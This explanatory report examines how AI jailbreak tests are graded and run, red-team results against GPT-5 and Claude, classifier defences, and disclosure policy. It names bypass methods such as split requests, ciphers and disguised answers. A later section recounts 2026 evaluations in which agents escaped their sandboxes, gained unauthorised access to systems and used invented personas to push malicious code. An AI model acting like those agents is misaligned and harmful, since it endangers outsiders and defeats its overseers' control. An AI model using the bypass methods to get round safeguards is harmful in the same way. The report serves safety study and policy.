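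Even a modest grading error could matter, because answers to jailbreaks are harder to grade than answers to direct requests. Wrongly flagging safe answers eight or nine percentage points more often under attack could by itself produce a gap of 7.57 points. Missed unsafe answers would make the gap look smaller. MLCommons says the unsafe rates are not precise estimates, and that comparing models graded in the same way removes part of the error.

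Asking the same questions with and without an attack doesn't remove all of the error that graders introduce. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular graders on more than five million answers and found that the graders' disagreement varied by up to 25% between attacks and 24% between models. If a grader makes more mistakes on role-play than on coded text, some of the measured difference between these attacks comes from the grader. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several graders and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

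### How repetition changes the score

Many AI graders also involve some randomness, so the same grader may judge an answer harmful on one reading and safe on the next. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they turned off the grader's randomness.

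Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates success. That is only partly right, because requiring ten unanimous verdicts is very strict. Even if a grader recognised a truly harmful answer 98% of the time, this rule would reject almost one such answer in five. The drop shows that many verdicts are unstable, but the true success rate may lie between the two figures. The order of the attacks stayed the same, which suggests that the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

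A model's answers to the same prompt vary randomly. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore collected ten answers to every attack and recorded the average score and the worst one. The average shows how reliably a jailbreak works, and the worst shows whether it can work at all. A test that collects only one answer can't distinguish a jailbreak that always works from one that worked once by chance.

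An attacker who can repeat a request has a higher chance of success than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, the chance over 90 attempts is about 60%.

This also matters for recent closed models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of being jailbroken in one attempt on chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, and Google may ban the account before the attacker makes 50 attempts. But few serious attackers would stop after one attempt, which is all the 5.7% figure covers.

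Repeating a harmful request can get a model to answer it even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, 100 times each without changing a word. When asked once, the model answered none of them. After 100 attempts, it had given at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests according to their strictest grader, and to 42% according to a rough check by hand.

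The comparison between direct requests and attacks should allow the same number of attempts for both. Otherwise, a tester who tries eleven jailbreaks and counts any success may credit the jailbreaks with answers that asking directly eleven times would also have produced. MLCommons avoids this problem by averaging results across attacks instead of counting a request as a success if any one attack works.

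Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Even the best grader in Mu's comparison had a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. At that rate, ten harmless answers would produce at least one false success about 45% of the time if the errors were independent. When a high score comes from many attempts, a human therefore needs to read the supposed successes.

### Why a model that refuses everything must not win

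A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on all the tests so far. It would give no unsafe answers with or without an attack, so its resilience gap would be zero. MLCommons recognises this problem and advises people to read its scores alongside tests of what the model can do.

Excessive caution, or over-refusal, is a fault in deployed models. Beyer and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to stab a balloon to make it pop, which a crude safeguard might block because of the word "stab". A benchmark that rewards only refusals encourages developers to build such safeguards. Some frustrated users will then switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which could leave them less safe even though the first model's score improved.

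The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. A model gains points for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. One of the public tests is FORTRESS, which Scale AI designed to measure both safeguards against national security risks and over-refusal.

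If refusals counted for two-thirds of an ordinary weighted average, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93, but one that refused half the harmful requests and answered 95% of the harmless ones would score only 65, slightly below the model that refused everything. Whether that is the right order depends on the harm. For help with biological weapons, many people would accept a lot of unnecessary refusals to avoid one dangerous answer. Artificial Analysis gives this reason for putting extra weight on refusals, and for now it limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns.

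Harmless requests could also help explain the negative gaps that MLCommons found. A tester could put one inside a known jailbreak template and see whether the model answers. If Gemma 4 31B refused a request for a recipe because it came in a role-play template, the model's safety under attack would come from recognising the template, and a new template might get past it. MLCommons says it may test this separately in future.

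MLCommons expects that refusing any prompt that resembles a known jailbreak would do little harm to ordinary users. This is plausible for odd strings of symbols, which few people send by accident, but less convincing for role-play, the most effective kind of attack in the benchmark, because novelists, teachers and game designers use it routinely.

The index is an imperfect guide to jailbreaks because it merges direct requests, attacks and harmless questions into one score, so a model that does badly under attack can offset that with good results on the other two. It also tests closed models through their companies' own services but runs open-weight models without any classifiers. The open-weight results therefore fairly reflect the risk from someone who downloads a model to misuse it, but overstate the risk when a company runs the same model behind a good classifier.

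## Why defenders say they must see attacks first, from the tests of GPT-5 and Claude

MLCommons and Artificial Analysis use known attacks to compare finished models. Developers also attack their own models, or invite others to, so they can find and fix weaknesses in the safeguards. The argument for doing this is that safeguards fail on inputs their builders did not foresee, and these failures stay hidden until someone tries the right input. Attackers will look for them, so defenders have to look first.

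Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a government announcement that the aim is to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) says the institute attacks safeguards to inform governments about the risks and to help developers improve their security. FAR.AI argues in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that every advanced model needs this scrutiny because "we’re only as safe as the most vulnerable model". None of these sources is neutral, since the testers earn their living from this work and the minister, whose government pays for it, wants it to look worthwhile.

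In July 2025, CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought that an attacker could do nothing with them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Although this was a hijacking rather than a jailbreak, it shows that even experts can miss how dangerous a flaw is until they try to exploit it.

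### What the testers of GPT-5 found

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The company had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice create a biological weapon, but as a precaution it assumed the model could. It trained GPT-5 to refuse requests for such help and added two classifiers. A fast one flags conversations about biology, and a slower one checks those conversations and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI also bans users who keep making such requests.

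OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, on subjects from violent attacks to biological weapons. The model is now obsolete, but few safeguards have such a detailed public test record. The main results for jailbreaks were:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, on crime, violence, hate and sexual content | Automated | 99.5–99.9% of answers safe |
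| 19 testers with biology PhDs | About 380 hours | 46 reported jailbreaks, of which 3 gave information of practical use for a weapon; the monitor would have blocked those 3 |
| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 good reports (0.98%); the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 answers that OpenAI checked, and the other 2 were grading errors |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours in one week | Several partial weaknesses, and a possible way past the monitoring that made the answers much worse |
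| UK AISI | May to August | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every layer |

The known jailbreaks alone would have given OpenAI little reason to keep looking, because they produced at most 5 unsafe answers per thousand. When the model was tested without its classifiers on prompts that biosafety experts had written to extract dangerous information, 92.1% of its answers were safe, which leaves about 79 unsafe answers per thousand. Some of the difference may come from the subject, because the known jailbreaks were not about biology.

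The monitor stopped most of what the model let through. On a deliberately hard set of examples, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, it caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, but about a third of its alarms were false.

FAR.AI and OpenAI describe the same week of testing differently. FAR.AI writes in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI mitigated the weakness before release. OpenAI writes that FAR.AI did not find a jailbreak that got past every layer and still produced high-quality answers. Both accounts can be true, because harmful text can get past the safeguards without being high quality. FAR.AI's phrase "real-time" also excludes account bans, which come later. Each organization had a reason to favor its own version, since FAR.AI's appears in a newsletter that asks for donations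 and OpenAI's appears in a document that justifies the release. They agree that the outside testing found weaknesses, which OpenAI then worked to fix.

UK AISI's jailbreaks got past the model's refusal training without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the output of most of them, but one evaded the monitor too. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the system card on release day, so a weakness found before release was not always fixed by then.

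### Four months of joint testing

UK AISI had begun attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May. Its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI says this work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, it changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers on the weak points.

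UK AISI found product settings that let harmful content go in or come out without passing through any classifier. These were among the most useful findings, and they had nothing to do with clever wording. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed them, however good the attacks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers got past early classifiers with misleading annotations, ciphers and requests split into harmless-looking pieces. They also built software that automatically improves weak jailbreaks, and used it to produce a universal one. Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) reports that UK AISI's biosecurity work with the two companies found "dozens of vulnerabilities". NIST (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at both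 companies.

The testers had help that no criminal would get. OpenAI let UK AISI read the monitor's reasoning and switched off account bans for its testers. Anthropic gave the government teams its safeguard designs and live classifier scores. Without this help, real attackers might have taken much longer to find some of the same weaknesses, or never found them. But real attackers have no deadline, and there are more of them. Giving a small team extra access is an easy way to make up for that, but it overstates how easily an outsider could find the same weaknesses.

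### How an attack becomes part of a defence

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are the best-documented example of turning attacks into a defence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifier should allow and block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for instance, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
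2. A helpful-only model writes thousands of requests and answers that fit each category.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier to read requests and another to read answers, adding many harmless examples to limit false alarms. The second classifier updates its verdict with every word and can stop an answer halfway.
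5. Outside testers attack the result, and Anthropic uses what they find to improve the next version.

Defenders can rewrite one successful attack into many training examples. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more kinds of rewriting generally caught more jailbreaks, which is fairly direct evidence that seeing attacks helps defenders.

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The testers submitted 113 reports, but no report had answers to all ten questions.

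Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because the attacker it had in mind was a novice who needs help with every step of a long process. A novice with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would have only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the same method works at every step.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes its success less impressive and puts it close to the useless model that refuses everything. The testers also found that the automated grader was easier to exploit than the classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring reports earned points with very long answers or harmless-sounding paraphrases, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many of those answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Another report exploited a programming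 error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack that it had kept out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the jailbreaks without classifiers and more than 95% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

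In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company blog post with the same title as the paper, gives the results. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions with one technique. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In the automated test, no single way of rewriting a request had gotten every question answered. The 95% block rate was probably accurate for the attacks in the test set, but it was little help in predicting what a few determined people could do in a week.

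### The 2026 version

Further testing showed two general ways around these classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that the model put back together, or have the model answer in disguised language. Both exploited the use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer. An answer in code words looks harmless unless it is read alongside the request that sets up the code.

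Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but cost 50% more. To cut costs, they added a cheap first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to it.

In the final version the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway while writing. If *a* stands for these numbers at one point in the text, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

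p = σ(w·a + b)

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so one odd word is less likely to set it off. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the verdict depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The first section's 90% example needed exactly this kind of independence.

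Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | Serious weaknesses found | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (old classifiers = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
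| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final version uses about 1% of the computing needed to run the model, down from 23.7%. It refuses one request in 2,000, or 0.05%. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the old classifiers in the table had already reached 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the redesign. The reduction in computing is the clearer achievement, and it makes a company much more likely to leave the safeguard running on all its traffic.

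There is less evidence that the final version is harder to break. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. If it were no better than the old classifiers, they would be expected to find about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The two-stage version is another reason for caution. Its paid testers also found no attack that got detailed enough answers to all the questions, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and a lot of effort.

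Attackers get worse answers from a model when they disguise their requests to get around such classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguised attacks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A defence that forces attackers to use disguises can therefore reduce harm even when it fails to block them, although the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise would weaken the model's answers less. Some leading models are easier to break. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, although Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack FAR.AI tried.

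### Does a patch fix anything?

Critics object that a patch may block one technique and leave the rest of its class open. If a developer blocks one cipher, for example, an attacker can pick another. Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, compares this to whack-a-mole and argues that patches do not fix the underlying weakness. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a decade of research brought slow progress even on "toy" problems, such as preventing tiny changes to a picture from fooling an image classifier. They expect language models to be harder still.

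Anthropic's partial answer is to defend against whole classes of attack. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in code, the company restructured its safeguards to address all attacks of that kind instead of blocking only that one. The exchange classifier likewise makes every code harder to use, including codes nobody has thought of yet. In Anthropic's automated test, the classifiers blocked most of the techniques that were missing from the training data.

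Even so, no fix so far has eliminated a whole class of attacks. The exchange classifier halved the rate of serious weaknesses, but testers still found a universal jailbreak for it. Defences tuned to known attacks can look strong until an attacker adapts to them, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Finding attacks early is therefore useful because it makes the next attack take more effort, but it does not prevent further attacks.

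### Do more attacks teach anything?

In an essay mainly about academic research, Rando complains that jailbreak papers have become a contest for slightly higher attack success rates, like the competitions once held on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. A typical paper takes a method that already works on some models and shows that a variation, such as a new fictional scenario for role-play, works 5% better. Readers already know that role-play works, so they learn almost nothing about why safeguards fail.

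Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. After the first famous account of how to exploit the flaw, the important work found entirely new ways to exploit it or ways to defend against it, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers on slightly different overflows.

This is a fair criticism of many papers, but not of the tests of GPT-5 and Claude. Rando says good attack research should break a defence that people claim is robust and show something new about how it fails. UK AISI met the first standard when it got past every layer of GPT-5's defences. The attacks that split a request into pieces met both, because they showed that reading requests and answers separately was a mistake.

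Colleagues also told Rando that minor papers train new researchers and build shared knowledge. He largely agrees, but would rather those researchers worked on more promising problems. A stronger reply is that an attack can be useful to a developer even if it is uninteresting as research. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* notes that automated jailbreaks could make it easier to produce training data for classifiers. Many variations on one idea are more useful for this than a single example, but the developer can generate them privately, without a published paper for each.

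### Could monitoring after release replace testing before it?

Soon after GPT-5 was released, at least three groups of researchers reported that they had found a jailbreak, according to SC Media. This supports the claim that someone will always look for jailbreaks, but researchers who announce their results are not the people OpenAI is worried about. The tests also cannot show how much harm the early repairs prevented, because nobody knows whether a criminal would have found the same weaknesses.

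A developer might therefore find it easier to release the model, watch how people use it and fix what goes wrong. OpenAI already relies on this in part. It expects serious misuse to take weeks or months of persistent requests, which gives it time to notice and ban the user. A month after GPT‑5's release, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would make the model answer all ten test questions.

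Monitoring shows what attackers do, which testers can only guess, and makes new jailbreaks harder to develop. Safeguards blocked participants on Gray Swan's platform about once every four messages, and by the end of the joint testing UK AISI could not find universal attacks on OpenAI's system without setting off many alarms. Anthropic's public demo lacked this protection. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and gave participants instant feedback from a grader, which made the jailbreak easier to find than it would be in practice.

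But the alarms that catch the person who develops a jailbreak may miss someone who copies a finished one, since the copier may need only a few messages. The DeepSeek jailbreak that FAR.AI found on social media was ready to use. Bans are also harder to apply when people use a model through another company's app, because OpenAI may not be able to tell that company's customers apart. OpenAI has therefore asked app developers to label each user, and it may cut off developers who refuse if dangerous requests keep coming through their apps.

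Monitoring can also miss attacks entirely. UK AISI found faulty settings that let harmful content through without triggering any moderation, so OpenAI could have watched its alarms for months without learning of the problem. Someone had to test the monitoring before anyone could rely on it. Even if monitoring detects an attack, the discovery may come too late when the answer helps someone build a weapon, because banning the user doesn't take back the answer. Pre-release testing is therefore hard to replace for the most dangerous subjects. For less serious harms, where a few bad answers do limited damage, a developer could reasonably test less and rely more on fixing problems as they appear.

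## Whether jailbreak tests themselves create misuse risk

A successful jailbreak test produces a working attack and often a set of harmful answers. Someone could steal, leak or publish them. Critics therefore argue that jailbreak testing can help the people testers want to stop.

The risk is greater when an attack also works on other models. Maple and colleagues cite earlier research that found such attacks, and FAR.AI used a jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that someone had developed against its predecessor. A tester who warns only one company may leave several others exposed. If one of the affected models is open-weight, a published attack stays useful indefinitely because nobody can patch the downloaded copies.

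Some people would use a published jailbreak to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks. Such a group may be unable to invent a jailbreak for a well-defended model, but it could copy a published one in minutes.

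However, the weakness existed before anyone tested for it. The test adds a chance that attackers learn about it sooner than they would have on their own, which matters less if the jailbreak is easy to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. Keeping one of those jailbreaks secret protects very little. Publishing one that took specialists months to develop is riskier, because it would save a criminal those months. Maple and colleagues judge their own publications in a similar way, by asking whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs.

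### What testers publish and what they hold back

MLCommons, FAR.AI and Anthropic have different rules, and Anthropic has two sets. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. A separate, unpaid programme takes reports of jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

| Who decides | What the public learns | What stays private | What outsiders cannot check |
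|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | A grade and resilience gap for each model, and averages for each hazard and kind of attack | The prompts, the code and the names of the attacks | Whether the attacks were well made, and why a given model did well or badly |
| FAR.AI | Flaws that a developer has not fixed or cannot fix | Flaws that a developer can fix, which go to the developer | Whether the developer's fix works |
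| Anthropic, biology | That the programme exists, and who says they take part | All jailbreaks, even after a fix, and the test questions | How many jailbreaks people found, and how Anthropic graded and fixed them |
| Anthropic, cyber | What the finder publishes, once both sides agree on timing | The finding until then | Little, if the finder does publish |

MLCommons treats every publication as irreversible and judges it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish results for each model once it can give margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons also withholds details to stop developers from training their models on the test.

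Because the prompts are not public, others cannot repeat the test from the published paper. MLCommons keeps the full records and lets authorised auditors see them, but the only outside check Maple and colleagues mention so far is a review of the attacks by a member of the consortium. An audit by someone with no ties to MLCommons could make the results more credible without making the prompts public.

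FAR.AI's rule is to publicise flaws that nobody can fix because, according to Struppek and colleagues, other companies, policymakers and researchers need to know about them to make decisions. This was reasonable in the DeepSeek case, since the working text was already on social media and FAR.AI described its attacks only in general terms. Attackers learned that an old jailbreak still worked, but companies hosting the model also learned that they needed their own filters. Readers still have to take the success rates on trust. When FAR.AI reports a flaw privately, the public depends on the developer and the tester to describe it accurately, which can be a problem, as their differing accounts of the GPT-5 tests show.

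Anthropic's biology bounty restricts outside checking the most. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the company grades their reports with an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the agreement never expires and does not clearly let participants warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. OpenAI's biology bounty has similar terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that researchers outside these bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak about biological weapons. That is overstated for Anthropic, which has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

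The cyber programme needs no NDA, and finders may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it more open because the US government had pressured the company over Fable 5, rather than because the risk was lower. A better reason to treat cyber and biological jailbreaks somewhat differently is that many people who defend computer networks can use news about hacking, while almost nobody outside a laboratory can use the text of a jailbreak about biological weapons. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not hiding the fact that someone found a jailbreak and that Anthropic fixed it.

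Outsiders have reason to want to check such fixes. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who reported two jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic marked them as resolved, but the researcher says that one later worked again with the same prompts. This is only the researcher's account, but a permanent NDA would keep this kind of dispute out of public view.

### The comparison with software flaws

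People who find flaws in ordinary software face a similar choice. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and stays quiet for a limited time, often a few months. The vendor writes a fix, users install it, and the finder publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has arranged this between researchers and companies since 1988. When Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5, it gave the standard justification for publishing, which is that published reports help people who repair software more than those who attack it.

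Publishing a flaw after it is fixed is, in one way, less dangerous for closed AI models than for software. Many people are slow to install software updates, and attackers can study an update to work out what it fixed. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once.

The time limit makes sense for jailbreaks too. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic is shortening the deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software, because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaws. Under the new policy, Anthropic aims to share details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or once there is a patch. Many jailbreaks are also easy to rediscover, but Anthropic's own biology bounty sets no date after which a finder may disclose one.

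The comparison works less well for fixes. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code and replace them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely, yet can be easy to exploit. Because patches for jailbreaks are often incomplete, it is hard to say when the waiting period should end.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google says it has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The two reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Tests of Anthropic's classifiers partly support this, since training on varied attacks helped to stop new ones, but testers eventually got past the classifiers. An incomplete fix is a good reason to leave the prompt out of a publication, but there should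 still be a disclosure deadline, because without one the public would learn least about the longest-lasting weaknesses.

Jailbreaks also differ from ordinary software flaws in who can act on the information. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its email software can update the software, but the possible victims of a biological weapon don't run the model and can do nothing with the text of a jailbreak. The model's developer can use the text, as can developers of other models with the same weakness, and they can all receive it privately. Everyone else needs to know only which models are weak and how badly.

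Open-weight models resemble software whose maker has stopped issuing updates. Disclosing a weakness still helps people decide what to avoid or protect further, but it cannot lead to a repair of the copies already in use, so there is much less reason to publish the attack itself.

When a software flaw affects many vendors, the CERT Coordination Center can alert them together and agree on a publication date. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". But many AI companies aren't ready to take even a simple report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

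### The tests that caused trouble in 2026

Besides what attackers could learn from a test, the test itself can lead an AI model to act directly against outsiders. This happened in several tests in 2026, although they were not jailbreak tests.

In July, UK AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine of its 43 runs, though most of the actions were part of one connected effort.

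In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts failed only narrowly and because of human vigilance.

The agents had started on 25 July, and UK AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute had no system monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty task description made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty description cannot be the whole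 explanation.

OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one outside partner had built all four evaluations.

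In the UK AISI and Anthropic cases, the testers had removed the cyber safeguards beforehand, so no jailbreak was necessary. These were capability evaluations, and the danger came from giving a capable agent a difficult task and a way to reach the outside world. A typical jailbreak attempt, by contrast, sends text to a protected model and gets text back. The models in the MLCommons benchmark, for example, had no tools they could use to attack anyone.

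However, the two kinds of test can overlap. If a tester jailbreaks an agent that can run programs and use the internet, the agent may be in much the same position as those in UK AISI's test. The tester then needs the same containment, even though the model started with its safeguards on.

### Safer conditions for testing

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its internal tests now run with a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

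Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

- Run the test in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and check the settings before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from this environment first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the model can solve the task without breaking the rules.
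- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

The wording of the instructions matters because Claude's testers had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have made the model doubt that the systems it found were real.

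Outside testing has resumed under these rules, which do not cover customers using protected models such as Fable 5. That exemption makes sense for ordinary customers, but a tester planning to defeat Fable 5's safeguards while it has live tools would be wise to follow the rules anyway.

UK AISI announced similar changes. Its staff must now justify granting internet access, which used to be the default, and the institute is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. In October, it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

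However, a model tested without internet access may look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers have that access. UK AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic by allowing only the connections a task needs. This seems better than cutting every test off from the internet, provided that someone checks the controls.

Outside investigators are also getting more access to these accidents than to the bounty reports. Anthropic has let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read transcripts from outside the period when its own incidents occurred and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A similar arrangement could let an outsider check how the company grades and fixes jailbreaks without making the jailbreaks public.

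### The legal position of outside testers

UK AISI tests models with the developers' permission, which most independent researchers don't have. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks the developer's usage policy, even if the researcher only wants to report the problem. Security researchers often rely on a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to punish people who follow its reporting rules. It is unclear whether these promises protect someone who reports a jailbreak, because many companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes.

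A researcher can get permission by joining a bounty, but usually has to sign an NDA. Researchers outside a bounty can write to the company, but may not get an answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports partly because a written record could help people sue them later. They have no direct evidence of this motive, and a poorly staffed inbox would explain the lack of a personal reply equally well.

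Under one proposal, NDAs would cover harmful answers and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer fixes the flaw or a set period passes. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading rules, accept reports all year and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

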